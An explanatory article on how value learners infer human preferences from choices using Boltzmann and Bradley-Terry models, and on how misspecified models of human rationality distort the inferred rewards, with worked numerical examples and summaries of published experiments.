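# Detecting when a value learner's model of human rationality is wrong

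## How a value learner reads choices, and what it assumes about people

A value learner is a system that infers a person's preferences from behaviour or feedback and acts on the result. Researchers build such systems because it is hard to write down, in a form a machine can use, everything that makes one outcome better than another for somebody. The learner tries to infer a reward function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is for the person. Nobody can observe a reward function directly, so the learner has to infer it only from choices, such as a purchase, a route to work or a preference between two chatbot answers.

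To work backwards from choices to a reward function, a value learner needs an assumption about how the reward function produces choices. This assumption is the human model, which some papers call a behavioural model or a planner. Someone who buys a doughnut may like doughnuts, may have pressed the wrong button, or may have meant to buy a salad and given in at the last moment. The purchase looks the same in all of these cases, so what the learner infers about the person's values depends on the human model. With a wrong human model, a learner can infer the wrong values from accurate records, and more records can make it more certain of those values.

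Inferring a reward function from a person's actions is called inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward function and finds behaviour that scores well. Many other things people do provide similar evidence. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) treat demonstrations, comparisons, spoken instructions and physical corrections alike, as cases where a person chooses roughly the best option for themselves from a set. Their least obvious example is switching a robot off. The person could have done nothing, so the robot can infer that they prefer its stopping to whatever it was about to do.

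### From values to choices

The most common human model holds that people choose better options more often and otherwise err at random. In its standard form, the Boltzmann model, the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × its value):

$$P(a) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, v(a))}{\sum_b \exp(\beta\, v(b))}$$

Here v(a) is the value of option a to the person, and the sum in the denominator runs over every option the person had, so the probabilities add up to 1. The function exp turns any number into a positive number, and adding 1 to its input multiplies its output by about 2.7.

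With two options the formula becomes simpler. Let r be the value of a salad minus the value of a doughnut. Then

$$P(\text{salad}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta r)}$$

If r is 1 and β is 1, the person takes the salad 73% of the time. If r is only 0.1, they take it about 52% of the time. So the model assumes, plausibly, that people make mistakes often when the options are nearly equal and rarely when one is much better.

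The rationality parameter β sets how strongly choices follow value. At β = 0, the person chooses at random. At β = 3, with r still at 1, the person chooses the salad 95% of the time, and as β grows without limit, the chance of an error approaches zero. Some papers use the inverse of β, often called temperature, so a larger number means more random choices.

The formula has a long history in psychology and economics, and Jeon and colleagues add a justification for it. Suppose we know only that a person's choices are, on average, within some margin of the best available. Of all the probability distributions that fit this description, the Boltzmann distribution assumes the least beyond it. A wider margin corresponds to a smaller β. This makes the Boltzmann distribution a reasonable default when nothing else is known about the person, but the argument does not support keeping it once something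 else is known, for instance that the person's mistakes tend to run in one direction.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) describes two other human models that are common in the field. One assumes the person acts optimally. The other, maximal causal entropy, assumes the person maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping their actions varied. Both are closely related to the Boltzmann model, and neither can represent systematic mistakes.

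### From choices back to values

Bayes' rule turns the human model around. The learner starts with a prior, which is its set of probabilities for the possible reward functions before it has any data. For each possible reward function, the human model supplies the likelihood: how probable the recorded choice would be if that reward function were the true one. Multiplying prior by likelihood, and rescaling so that everything adds up to one, gives the posterior, the learner's probabilities after the data. For a series of choices the rule is

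$$P(r \mid \text{choices}) \propto P(r) \times \prod_i P(\text{choice}_i \mid r)$$

where the symbol ∏ means that the likelihoods of the separate choices multiply together.

Suppose a learner considers only two hypotheses, r = +1 (the person prefers salad) and r = −1 (the person prefers doughnuts), and starts with even odds. The person orders a salad. With β = 1, that order has probability 0.73 under the first hypothesis and 0.27 under the second, so the odds move to 2.7 to 1 in favour of salad. Each further salad multiplies the odds by 2.7, and each doughnut divides them by 2.7. After seven salads and three doughnuts, the odds are about 55 to 1.

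The strength of that conclusion depends on the human model as much as on the orders. If the learner had assumed β = 3, each salad would have multiplied the odds by 20, while with β = 0, no number of salads would have changed them. Multiplying the odds for each order also assumes that the errors in different orders are independent.

Practical systems rarely carry out the full calculation, because there are far too many possible reward functions to list. Instead, they approximate the posterior or look for the maximum likelihood estimate, the single reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. The human model plays the same role in both methods as it does in the full calculation.

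### The same formula inside language models

Developers of language models use the two-option version on a large scale. A rater reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give each response a score that accounts for the marks. The developers then train the language model to produce responses that score well. The statistical assumption underneath is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

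$$P(y \text{ beats } y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here x is the prompt, y and y′ are the two responses, and r is the score. This is the lunch formula with responses in place of dishes and β set to 1. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes it as the predominant approach to learning from comparisons. The formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the result, and a reward model's score for a single response means little by itself.

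Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied the method to large neural networks. Raters compared video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and the model assumed that the probability of preferring a clip depended on its total reward. The paper likens these scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the current method for language models, which minimises −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over a fixed set of comparisons. This loss is small when the preferred response scores far above the rejected one and large when the order is reversed. The preference labels often come from human annotators, but a language model may supply some or all of them, and the model of "human"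 choices then partly describes the choices of a language model.

Many people who use the formula don't much care how accurate it is as psychology. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes it as a local approximation to a complex feedback process, useful because it yields a simple training objective. That defence is fair if the goal is a network that ranks responses roughly as raters do, but weaker if the goal is to find out what the raters want.

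Christiano and colleagues had already corrected for one flaw in the formula. The formula implies that errors die out as the difference in reward between two clips grows, but real raters make some slips at a constant rate however obvious the answer. They therefore assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, so the model never predicts more than 95% agreement on any comparison. This change makes the human model more realistic, but it only adds another kind of random error.

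### Noise and bias

Random error does little harm once a learner has seen many choices. Suppose a person prefers salad with r = 1 and errs as the Boltzmann model describes. Ten orders might split five and five, and the learner would then underrate the salad. Over a thousand orders, the share of salads will be close to 73% and the estimate of r close to 1, because the uncertainty shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of orders.

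A systematic bias shifts choices in the same direction each time, so more data does not average it out. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A learner that treats departures from the best choice as random errors cannot explain daily smoking that way, so it concludes that the person values smoking.

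Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, show the same weakness in prediction. A person walks to work by route A four days running, although route B is better. If the learner already knows the person's reward function and cannot revise it, the Boltzmann model still predicts route B with high confidence on the fifth day, because it treats each detour as an accident unrelated to the next. But people repeat their mistakes, out of habit or because the same limitation is still there. A learner that can revise the reward function can easily explain the detours by deciding that the person likes route A.

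*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) tested estimating β from the data instead of fixing it, using simulated people who gave too little weight to future rewards. Estimating β helped, but a tuned Boltzmann model could not always describe the biased behaviour accurately. An example from *Human irrationality* (2021) shows why. In a small grid world, one reward lies at the bottom and another at the top, and a simulated person who plans only a few steps ahead can take account of only the one at the bottom. When this person heads for the bottom, a Boltzmann learner infers that the reward there cannot be much worse than the one at the top. Changing β makes the learner more or less sure of this, but does not let it consider that the person never took the top reward into account.

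Statisticians call a model misspecified when the truth lies outside the set of possibilities it covers, so that no amount of data can lead the learner there. Steinhardt, in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a flexible model fits accidents in a small sample, a problem that more data fixes. Steinhardt illustrates misspecification with a straight line fitted to a curve. However many points there are, the best line depends on which stretch of the curve they come from, and a line that fits one stretch well is badly wrong on another.

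Skalse and Abate give the condition an exact form for value learning. Let R* be the person's true reward function, let g be the process by which the person really turns a reward function into behaviour, and let f be the learner's human model. With unlimited data the learner settles on some reward function R_H for which

$$f(R_H) = g(R^*)$$

The learner infers whatever values would have produced the observed behaviour *if its human model were right*. When f and g are the same process, R_H is as good an answer as behaviour can give. When they differ, R_H may or may not be close enough to R* for the purpose at hand, and formal results exist on which differences do harm. Skalse and Abate think it will never be realistic to expect a human model entirely free of misspecification, except perhaps in narrow domains. That seems right, so finding some error in a human model is unsurprising, and what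 matters is whether the error distorts the inferred values.

### Where the errors come from

A learner can be wrong about how people decide, what they might value, or what they knew and were able to do. Steinhardt and Evans give examples of most of these errors in an AI Alignment Forum post on inverse reinforcement learning.

Steinhardt and Evans's fullest example of a wrong account of *deciding* is Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task such as writing a paper. Each day she can work, at a cost of 1, or wait. Finishing brings a reward, minus a tiny amount for each day of delay. A fully rational Alice would do the task on the first day or never. The real Alice cares about the task but puts it off until the last possible day. They ran two learners on her choices. The first assumed that Alice was optimal apart from an unknown amount of random noise. After she had waited six days,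 it assigned a very high probability to the task being worth less to her than the effort. The second also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight people give an outcome falls steeply over the first stretch of delay, so effort today seems worse than the same effort tomorrow. This learner never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring about the task.

When Alice finally worked on the ninth day, the first learner's estimate of R jumped back to roughly where it had started. No rational plan involves waiting eight days and then working, so the learner attributed the whole sequence to a high level of noise and discarded its earlier inferences. A noise parameter can therefore hide evidence that the human model is wrong. The learner ended up with vague beliefs about Alice, when it could have inferred that its assumptions about how she makes decisions were mistaken.

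A value learner also relies on assumptions about which actions count as decisions. If somebody attacks a pilot in the cockpit and the pilot hits back by reflex, the blow may or may not be evidence of what the pilot values. Software that labels actions in video will either label the blow as a decision or not, and the value learner will use that label.

The second source of error is the *reward hypothesis space*, the set of reward functions the learner can consider. If the true reward function is not in this set, the learner cannot infer it, even with a perfect model of human decision-making. Steinhardt's example is a learner that infers tastes in drinks from purchases. Buyers want cold drinks on warm days, but the data don't include temperature. The learner may then attribute the effect to something else that varies with the weather, become less certain about everyone's tastes, or infer that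 buyers value hot and cold drinks more equally, so that random error can explain the switching. Steinhardt expects a mixture of all three in practice.

Reward models for language models also make assumptions about people that can be wrong. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, typically because a different quality decides each comparison. A model that gives each response a single score cannot reproduce such a cycle. The paper also notes that annotators differ from one another, while the standard reward model gives each response one score for all of them.

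Finally, a learner can be wrong about what the person *knew or could have done*. If somebody walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes they knew it was closed may infer that they like walks. Somebody might take a drug that is widely known not to work because of a false belief, because they picked up the wrong bottle or because they want the side effects, and each reason would imply a different preference. Somebody keeps forgetting a password and resetting it, and the learner infers that resetting passwords is the goal. Steinhardt and Evans give these three examples and add that a learner may wrongly assume that a person can do something, and so infer from their not doing it that they strongly prefer not to.

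In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied errors about which options a person is choosing between. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy wrapping without noticing the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packets concludes that the shopper likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts. The Boltzmann formula sums over the options in its denominator, so a wrong list of options distorts the inference even when the rest of the formula is right.

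People may also not know their own tastes. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider a film recommender whose user tries several genres before finding that they like thrillers. The early choices are exploration, and a value learner that treats them as settled preferences will misread them. They note that the ordinary Boltzmann model describes neither learning nor exploration, and instead propose a Boltzmann chooser that acts on an estimate of the reward, which approaches the truth over time.

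These sources overlap. One could describe the shopper as paying poor attention (a fact about deciding) or as having only one option (a fact about the choice set), and the mathematics can often represent either. Distinguishing the sources is still useful because each has a different remedy: a better theory of decisions, a richer set of reward functions, or better records of what was on offer.

Steinhardt and Evans explain why a wrong model of humans may still predict behavior well. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. The theory that this person enjoys boring work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A theory that includes the goal could predict all 100, but a small flaw in its account of how the work leads to the goal can reduce its score below 99. A learner that selects for accuracy will then choose the theory that is wrong about what the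 person values. That theory will predict more boring work even when a shortcut to the goal becomes available.

Steinhardt and Evans give an even harder example in Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a universally effective treatment existed, perhaps out of denial. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour well across a wide range of real and imagined circumstances, but they hold that it may still be false.

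### A hundred lunches

A small numerical example shows the problem. A person orders lunch 100 times, choosing each time between a salad and a doughnut. They choose the salad on 40 of the 50 days when they order in the morning, and on 10 of the 50 days when they order at the counter. The learner uses the Boltzmann model with β = 1 to estimate r, the value of the salad minus the value of the doughnut. It starts with a flat prior, which treats every value of r as equally plausible, and assumes that r is the same on all 100 occasions.

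With a flat prior, the most probable r is the one whose predicted share of salads equals the recorded share. The person ordered 50 salads in 100 lunches, and the formula gives 50% exactly when r = 0, so the most probable r is 0. The standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically strays by chance, is 1/√(n·p·(1−p)), where n is the number of orders and p is the share of salads. Here that is 1/√(100 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 0.2. Repeating the calculation for each half of the data gives very different results.

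| Orders used | Salads | Estimate of r | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 in the morning | 40 | +1.39 | 0.35 |
| 50 at the counter | 10 | −1.39 | 0.35 |
| All 100 | 50 | 0 | 0.20 |

The figure 1.39 is the natural logarithm of 4, because salads outnumber doughnuts four to one in the morning and the ratio is reversed at the counter. Either half alone shows a clear preference. A learner that pools the halves estimates r at 0, meaning the person is indifferent, and puts about 95% of its probability on values between −0.4 and +0.4. Both +1.39 and −1.39 lie almost seven standard errors from that estimate, and under the learner's human model the 100 orders are about five billion times more probable if r is 0 than if r is either of those values. Ten thousand orders in the same proportions would leave the estimate at 0 and cut the standard error to 0.02.

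As in Steinhardt's drinks example, the model omits something that affects the choice, and the inferred values of the two options have moved closer together to compensate. The estimate of zero also depends on how many orders the person placed in each setting. If 80 of the 100 orders had been placed in the morning and 20 at the counter, with the same habits in each place, 68 would have been salads and the estimate would have been +0.75. With the proportions reversed, it would have been −0.75. Pukdee and colleagues prove the general result for Bradley-Terry models: when the data do not follow the model, training finds the scores whose predictions come closest on average, with each kind of comparison weighted by how often it occurs. A change in the person's timetable could therefore change the estimate even if their tastes stayed the same.

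Estimating β as well would not help. With just these two dishes, β and r appear in the formula only as a product, and the best-fitting product is zero. The learner can interpret that as a person who doesn't care what they eat or as one who chooses at random. It cannot represent someone who usually wants one thing at nine o'clock and another at noon.

These numbers don't determine r, because any of the sources of error could have produced them. The person may want to eat salad but give in to temptation when the doughnuts are in sight, in which case +1.39 is the better guide. Hunger may change how much each dish is worth, so that no single r exists. Or the salads at the counter may be wilted by noon, in which case the counter orders reveal little about how much the person values salad in general.

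Evans and colleagues built a model that can represent the first of these explanations and tested it on a very similar case, in which a simulated person ends up at a doughnut shop on two outings and a vegetarian café on one. Their model allows for hyperbolic discounting and takes account of the routes as well as the destinations. It gave a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café, whereas a model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and attributed the café visit to noise. The 0.59 is not much better than even, and it rose when they lowered the prior probability of high noise. That much uncertainty is about right for three outings, whereas the pooled learner has almost none after its hundred lunches.

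## How far a wrong human model distorts the inferred values

In the lunch example, the pooled learner got the person's values badly wrong, and its human model was also badly wrong. If the person really values salad at +1.39, the model predicts salads on 80% of days at the counter, but the person took them on 20%. A more realistic worry is a model that is nearly right. Under some assumptions, researchers have proved that small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred values, so only large errors are worth detecting and each improvement to the model helps. Under other assumptions, they have proved that a small error can reverse the inferred values, so a good model is not enough.

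### Measuring the error in a human model

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether the size of the error in the model limits the size of the error in the reward function. To measure the error in the model, they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the person's real choice probabilities p and the model's probabilities q:

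$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \ln \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

The divergence is zero when the model's predictions match the person's behavior exactly, and infinite if the model rules out something the person sometimes does. If the person takes the salad 78% of the time and the model predicts 80%, the divergence is about 0.001. In the lunch example, where the person takes it 20% of the time and the model predicts 80%, the divergence is 0.83. The error in the reward function is measured as the squared distance between the inferred and true values of its parameters, such as r in the lunch example.

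Their first theorem concerns actions that vary continuously, such as the angle of a steering wheel. For any human model, any set of recorded actions and any divergence, however small, some possible person stays within that divergence of the model in every situation but has a true reward function far from the inferred one. The squared error is more than half the largest that the reward hypothesis space allows. Every recorded action is the one this person was most likely to take, so the error is not due to an unlucky sample.

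Hong and colleagues construct such a person by starting with someone who behaves exactly as the model predicts, then making them much more likely to choose actions in a very narrow band around each recorded action. Narrow bands hardly change the divergence, but all the learner's data come from inside them. In their example, actions range from 0 to 1, and a parameter θ between 0 and 1 sets which end the person prefers. The person's θ is close to 0, but they greatly overrate a very narrow range of actions around 1. The learner sees a single action at 1 and infers that θ is close to 1.

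Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, and that seems right. For it to happen, a real person would need to be strongly biased towards exactly the recorded actions and not at all towards nearly identical ones.

### When a small error stays small

The second theorem rules out such people with a condition called strong log-concavity. Plot the logarithm of the probability of a choice against the reward parameter. The condition requires this curve to bend downwards everywhere by at least some amount c, both for the real person and for the model. Then

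$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(\text{true} \,\|\, \text{assumed})\big]$$

where θ* is the true parameter and θ̂ the inferred one. The left side averages over the datasets the person might produce. The right side averages over the situations the person actually gets into, so errors about situations they never meet cost nothing.

With unlimited data, the bound follows from comparing how well the true and inferred reward functions fit the person's choices. Under the assumed model, the true reward function fits worse than the person's real choice probabilities do, and the average gap per choice is the KL divergence. No reward function can fit better on average than the real probabilities, so the inferred one can fit better than the true one by at most that divergence. Strong log-concavity makes the fit fall by at least c/2 times the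 squared distance from the best-fitting parameter, so the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters is at most 2/c times the divergence.

In the lunch example, suppose again that +1.39 is the right answer. The divergence is 0 in the morning and 0.83 at the counter, for an average of 0.42. For the two-option formula with β = 1, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted share of salads. If the learner considers only values of r between −1.39 and +1.39, the curvature is at least 0.16. The bound on the squared error is then 5.2, so the estimate can be off by at most 2.3, and the actual error is 1.39.

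If the learner considers values from −3 to +3, c falls to 0.045 and the bound on the error rises to 4.3, which excludes almost nothing. With no limit on r, no positive c exists, because the curve flattens at the extremes. So even the simplest Boltzmann model meets the condition only when the learner restricts the range of rewards.

Intuitively, Hong and colleagues explain, the condition means that once an action starts to become less appealing as a reward parameter rises, further increases must not make it more appealing. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. But they give a simple navigation problem that violates the condition. On a three-by-three grid, moving up is the best first step when the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. This can easily happen in planning because the same first step can lead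 to different goals.

They also bound the divergence itself for two biases. One is a wrong belief about the dynamics, meaning how actions change the world. The other is a wrong discount factor γ, the weight a person gives to a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. In both cases the divergence is at most proportional to the size of the bias, but the constants are very large. With five actions, a largest reward of 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the bound is 500. That is too large to use for setting a safety margin, so the case for optimism rests mainly on the experiments.

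### Tests on grids and a lunar lander

The grid experiments used three 8-by-4 maps. A simulated person could head for a goal worth 3, avoiding lava, or settle for a nearer waypoint worth 1. Moves went astray 30% of the time. The learner knew everything except the goal's value, which it chose from 64 values between 1 and 4. Some simulated people underestimated the chance of going astray, and others gave too little weight to the future. On all three maps, a small divergence came with a small error in the goal's value, and the error grew less than proportionally as the divergence rose. The divergence predicted the error better than the size of the bias did, because the same misjudgement about going astray caused a larger error on one map than on the others.

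Hong and colleagues then used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer which of 32 horizontal positions the pad was in from 10,000 observations of play. With simulated pilots that misjudged the engines or had only partly learned the game, the results followed the same pattern.

To collect human data, the researchers had ten people play a version of the game and trained a network to imitate their pooled flights. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had flown far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off centre. The learner started with a model of near-perfect flying, and the researchers mixed in the imitation of real players in growing proportions. The learner's estimate of the pad's position improved as the proportion grew, and a small error in the model never caused a large error in the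 estimate.

This is encouraging, but the tests were easy in two respects. The learner had to find only one number in each test. In the human test, the model also improved by moving straight towards the right answer, whereas a psychologist who corrects one bias in a model may leave another uncorrected.

### Errors that preserve the ranking and errors that reverse it

Skalse and Abate judge an inferred reward function by how it ranks policies, which are complete rules for what to do in each situation. If two reward functions rank every policy the same way, a system acting in the same environment can use either with the same result. In 2023, they proved that a Boltzmann learner with unlimited data still gets this ranking right if its only mistake is the value of β. If the lunch learner assumes β = 1 and the truth is 2, it infers +1.39 instead of +0.69, but it still ranks salad first. With limited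 data, a wrong β can still make the learner overconfident or underconfident. The proof also requires a single β for all situations, so it does not cover someone who chooses more carefully at work than at lunch.

They showed that no other error in the Boltzmann model is guaranteed to preserve the ranking. If the learner only needs to identify the best policies, it can tolerate any error as long as the person has some chance of taking each action and is most likely to take the best ones. A learner that assumes people always act optimally cannot tolerate any error.

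Neither guarantee covers a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct ranking. In 2023 they had presumed that it would, and left the question for later work.

That proof needs a measure of the distance between two reward functions. The measure first removes differences that cannot affect the ranking of policies, such as giving a reward earlier and taking back the equivalent amount later, or moving reward between the possible outcomes of one action while keeping the average the same. It then scales every reward function to the same length, since doubling all rewards changes no ranking, and takes half the straight-line distance between the results. The distance is 0 if the two rankings are the same and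 1 if they are opposite. A reward function that ranks all policies equally is 0.5 from any that does not. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss when a system acts on the inferred reward function instead of the true one, where the loss is measured as a share of the difference in true reward between the best and worst policies.

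On this scale, any error in the discount factor, however small, can put the inferred reward function 0.5 away from the true one, provided that actions have some effect on what happens next. Skalse and Abate describe such a pair as nearly orthogonal, meaning that one tells you almost nothing about the other. (That slightly overstates it. By their formula, reward functions at exact right angles are 0.71 apart.)

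A small case, which adds numbers to one of theirs, shows how this happens. A person can go straight to a destination or travel through a stopover. Their discount factor is 0.90, and the learner assumes 0.91. The person goes straight 73% of the time, so with β = 1 the learner looks for reward functions that make going straight better by 1. Two of them are:

| | Reward function A | Reward function B |
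|---|---|---|
| Going straight | 1 | 1 |
| First leg, to the stopover | 0 | +182 |
| Second leg, from the stopover | 0 | −200 |
| Advantage of going straight, discount factor 0.91 | +1 | +1 |
| Advantage of going straight, discount factor 0.90 | +1 | −1 |

Both fit the behaviour perfectly, and more data of the same kind will not distinguish them. If the learner settles on B and the system then plans with the person's real discount factor, it will choose the stopover. A smaller error can cause the same reversal, as when the assumed factor is 0.901 and the rewards are 1,802 and −2,000. Planning with the learner's factor does not help either, because the data do not determine how the person's true reward function ranks the routes under that factor.

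If the learner had assumed the right discount factor, 0.90, B would not have fitted the behaviour. Other reward functions with large rewards that cancel would have fitted, such as +180 for the first leg and −200 for the second. But all of them would have ranked the routes as A does, so the learner's choice among them would not have mattered. In this setting, having many reward functions that fit does harm only when the discount factor is also wrong. Taking out a loan is a real choice with the same structure as B, a benefit now and a cost later. The closer the benefit and the cost come to cancelling, the more a small error in the discount factor matters.

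Errors about dynamics have a similar effect. Suppose a floor is slippery, so a step to the right is equally likely to go straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One reward function gives 1 for each move. Another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1 on the slippery floor, so they lead to the same behaviour there. On a dry floor the step always goes straight, so the first function rewards it and the second penalises it. Skalse and Abate proved that a mistake about a single action in a single situation is enough to cause an error this large.

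### Why the two verdicts differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the way each group measures error. With only two options, as at lunch, it is easy to compare the measures:

| True r | Inferred r | Squared difference | Skalse and Abate's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.01 | −0.01 | 0.0004 | 1 |
| +1 | +10 | 81 | 0 |
| +1.39 | 0 | 1.9 | 0.5 |

Skalse and Abate object to squared difference because it can be tiny when the ranking is reversed and enormous when the ranking is right, as in the first two rows. But their own measure gives the worst possible score to a mistake about someone who hardly cares which dish they get. This affects another of their theorems, which shows that no human model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward function is safe against small changes in behaviour. The theorem holds partly because a tiny change can reverse a preference that was almost zero.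 Whether that reversal matters depends on what else the system will do with the inferred reward function.

Hong and colleagues' assumption that one reward function fits the data best makes a larger difference. In the stopover case, every mixture of A and B fits equally well, so the curve that should bend by at least c is flat. Assuming strong log-concavity therefore excludes the whole problem. Skalse and Abate point out that a unique best fit is rare in real problems, and that Hong and colleagues do not say whether strong log-concavity usually holds. Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relies on their bound where its conditions fail could get catastrophically bad inferences without knowing it.

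The bound from Hong and colleagues holds on average over datasets, while Skalse and Abate ask for a guarantee that covers every reward function, so a single bad pair breaks it. A learner whose prior favours small or simple rewards would correctly choose A over B. Skalse and Abate noted in 2023 that the problem with the discount factor disappears if only one step in the environment can carry a reward. Restrictions like these help only if they don't exclude the true reward function.

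The theorems are compatible, and which of them matters depends on the learner. If the learner has only a few unknown numbers to infer, and each visibly affects the person's choices, a better human model should lead to more accurate values. If it can infer almost any reward function over long sequences of actions, even a human model that closely matches behaviour guarantees very little about the inferred values. The error may also go undetected, since a Boltzmann learner can fit almost any behaviour with some reward function.

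### What particular mistakes did in experiments

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan compared learners that knew a simulated person's bias with learners that assumed Boltzmann choice. The biases included short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control over chance. In 20 small random environments, each with 64 possible reward functions, a learner that assumed Boltzmann choice could score worse than if it had ignored the data and kept its prior, which gave the true reward function a probability of 1 in 64. The score penalises confident mistakes heavily.

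A learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength usually did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann choice. Even a learner that confused two forms of short-sightedness, planning only a few steps ahead and discounting the future heavily, did better than one that ignored short-sightedness. This doesn't contradict the theorem about discount factors, because a list of 64 simple reward functions is unlikely to include anything like B.

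A bias can even help a learner that knows about it. Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated a driver with one of four possible reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars under all four, so the learner found out almost nothing about which one the driver had. A driver who planned only three steps ahead merged if speed mattered little to them and swerved off the road to overtake if it mattered a lot, which gave the learner half of the information it needed to identify the reward function. So the loss in the random environments came from the mismatch between the person and the learner's model of them.

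Freedman and colleagues measured the harm done when a learner is wrong about which options a person is choosing from. On four grids with lava, a simulated person picked the best route from their own list, while the learner assumed a different list. The table gives the average regret, which is the reward the learner lost compared with one that had the right list. For scale, reaching the goal earned a reward of 2.

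| Where the best route was | The learner's list | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| On both lists | Only part of the person's list | 0.04 |
| On both lists | All of the person's list and more | −0.04 |
| On both lists | Overlapped with the person's list | −0.001 |
| Only on the learner's list | All of the person's list and more | 0.23 |
| Only on the learner's list | Overlapped with the person's list | 2.06 |

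The median regret was zero in every row, so most wrong lists did no harm. The average in the last row reflects a few cases of high regret, the highest being 24.7. In these cases, the person's choice could be the worst route on the learner's list. For example, someone who knows only two bad routes takes the one with slightly less lava. If all the other routes on the learner's list are shorter and have less lava, the learner infers that the person likes long routes and lava.

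Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest assuming a long list. If the learner's list includes everything the person considered, it will normally include something worse than what they chose, which prevents a complete reversal. But a long list can also cause errors. In another test, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the learner assumed they had also rejected a route that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere. That one extra route led to a regret of 0.67. The shopper who never noticed the cheaper peanuts is a similar case, so the advice protects better against the worst errors than against the common ones.

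People may also behave differently when they know that a machine is learning from them. Someone showing a robot where it may walk might cross the grass on purpose, to make clear that grass is allowed. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) proved that wrongly expecting a person to teach is never better, and can be worse, than wrongly expecting them simply to pursue their own goals. A learner that expects people to pursue their own goals is, by definition, the best match for a person who does so, so a learner that expects teaching can't do better with that person. If the person then starts teaching the first learner, the results are at least as good as before.

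They then used data from 60 people who moved through a coloured grid. Each of three colours was either safe or deducted 2 points, which gives eight possible reward functions. Some participants played only for their own points, and others also earned whatever a later learner scored after watching them. As the proof predicts, assuming that people were teaching when they were playing for themselves was a worse mistake than the reverse. More surprisingly, assuming that people were teaching gave no advantage even when they were trying to teach.

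One reason is that the teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of the people asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the accuracy of the learner that expected teaching fell to 90%, while the other learner's accuracy hardly changed. That drop was too small to explain the result, so the real teachers must have departed from the model in other ways too.

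Replacing the teaching model with one that predicted people's moves much better did not help. Milli and Dragan show why with an invented set of nine observations, in which people with one of two preferences take one of three actions. One model assigns the nine actions four times the probability that the other does, but it infers the preferences less well, giving the correct ones a joint probability of 0.125 against the other's 0.148. It predicts better because of an action that only people with one of the preferences take. Both models infer the preference correctly from that action, so predicting it better adds nothing to the inference. The other model is more accurate on the only ambiguous action. The theory that someone enjoys 99 days of boring work similarly predicts behavior better but is a worse guide to values.

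### Which errors are worth detecting

Nobody has compared all these errors on one scale, so the order below is a judgement. Errors that reversed preferences or misled learners in fairly ordinary conditions come first. A slightly wrong discount factor comes third because its damage depends so much on which reward functions the learner can consider, though it could rank first for a very flexible learner.

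| Rank | Error | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Treating options the person never considered as rejected | Usually none, but occasionally a complete reversal |
| 2 | Treating a systematic bias as random error | Can be worse than ignoring the data |
| 3 | A slightly wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics | Small in simple tests, with no limit on how misleading it can be in theory |
| 4 | Expecting teaching from people who are not teaching | Conclusions that are too strong |
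| 5 | The right type of bias with the wrong strength | Often modest |
| 6 | Missing the fact that people are teaching | Conclusions that are too weak |
| 7 | A wrong β that is the same in all situations | The wrong degree of confidence, but the right ranking with enough data |

Estimating β from the data, by itself, therefore corrects the least harmful error in the table.

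## When behaviour can reveal the error and when it cannot

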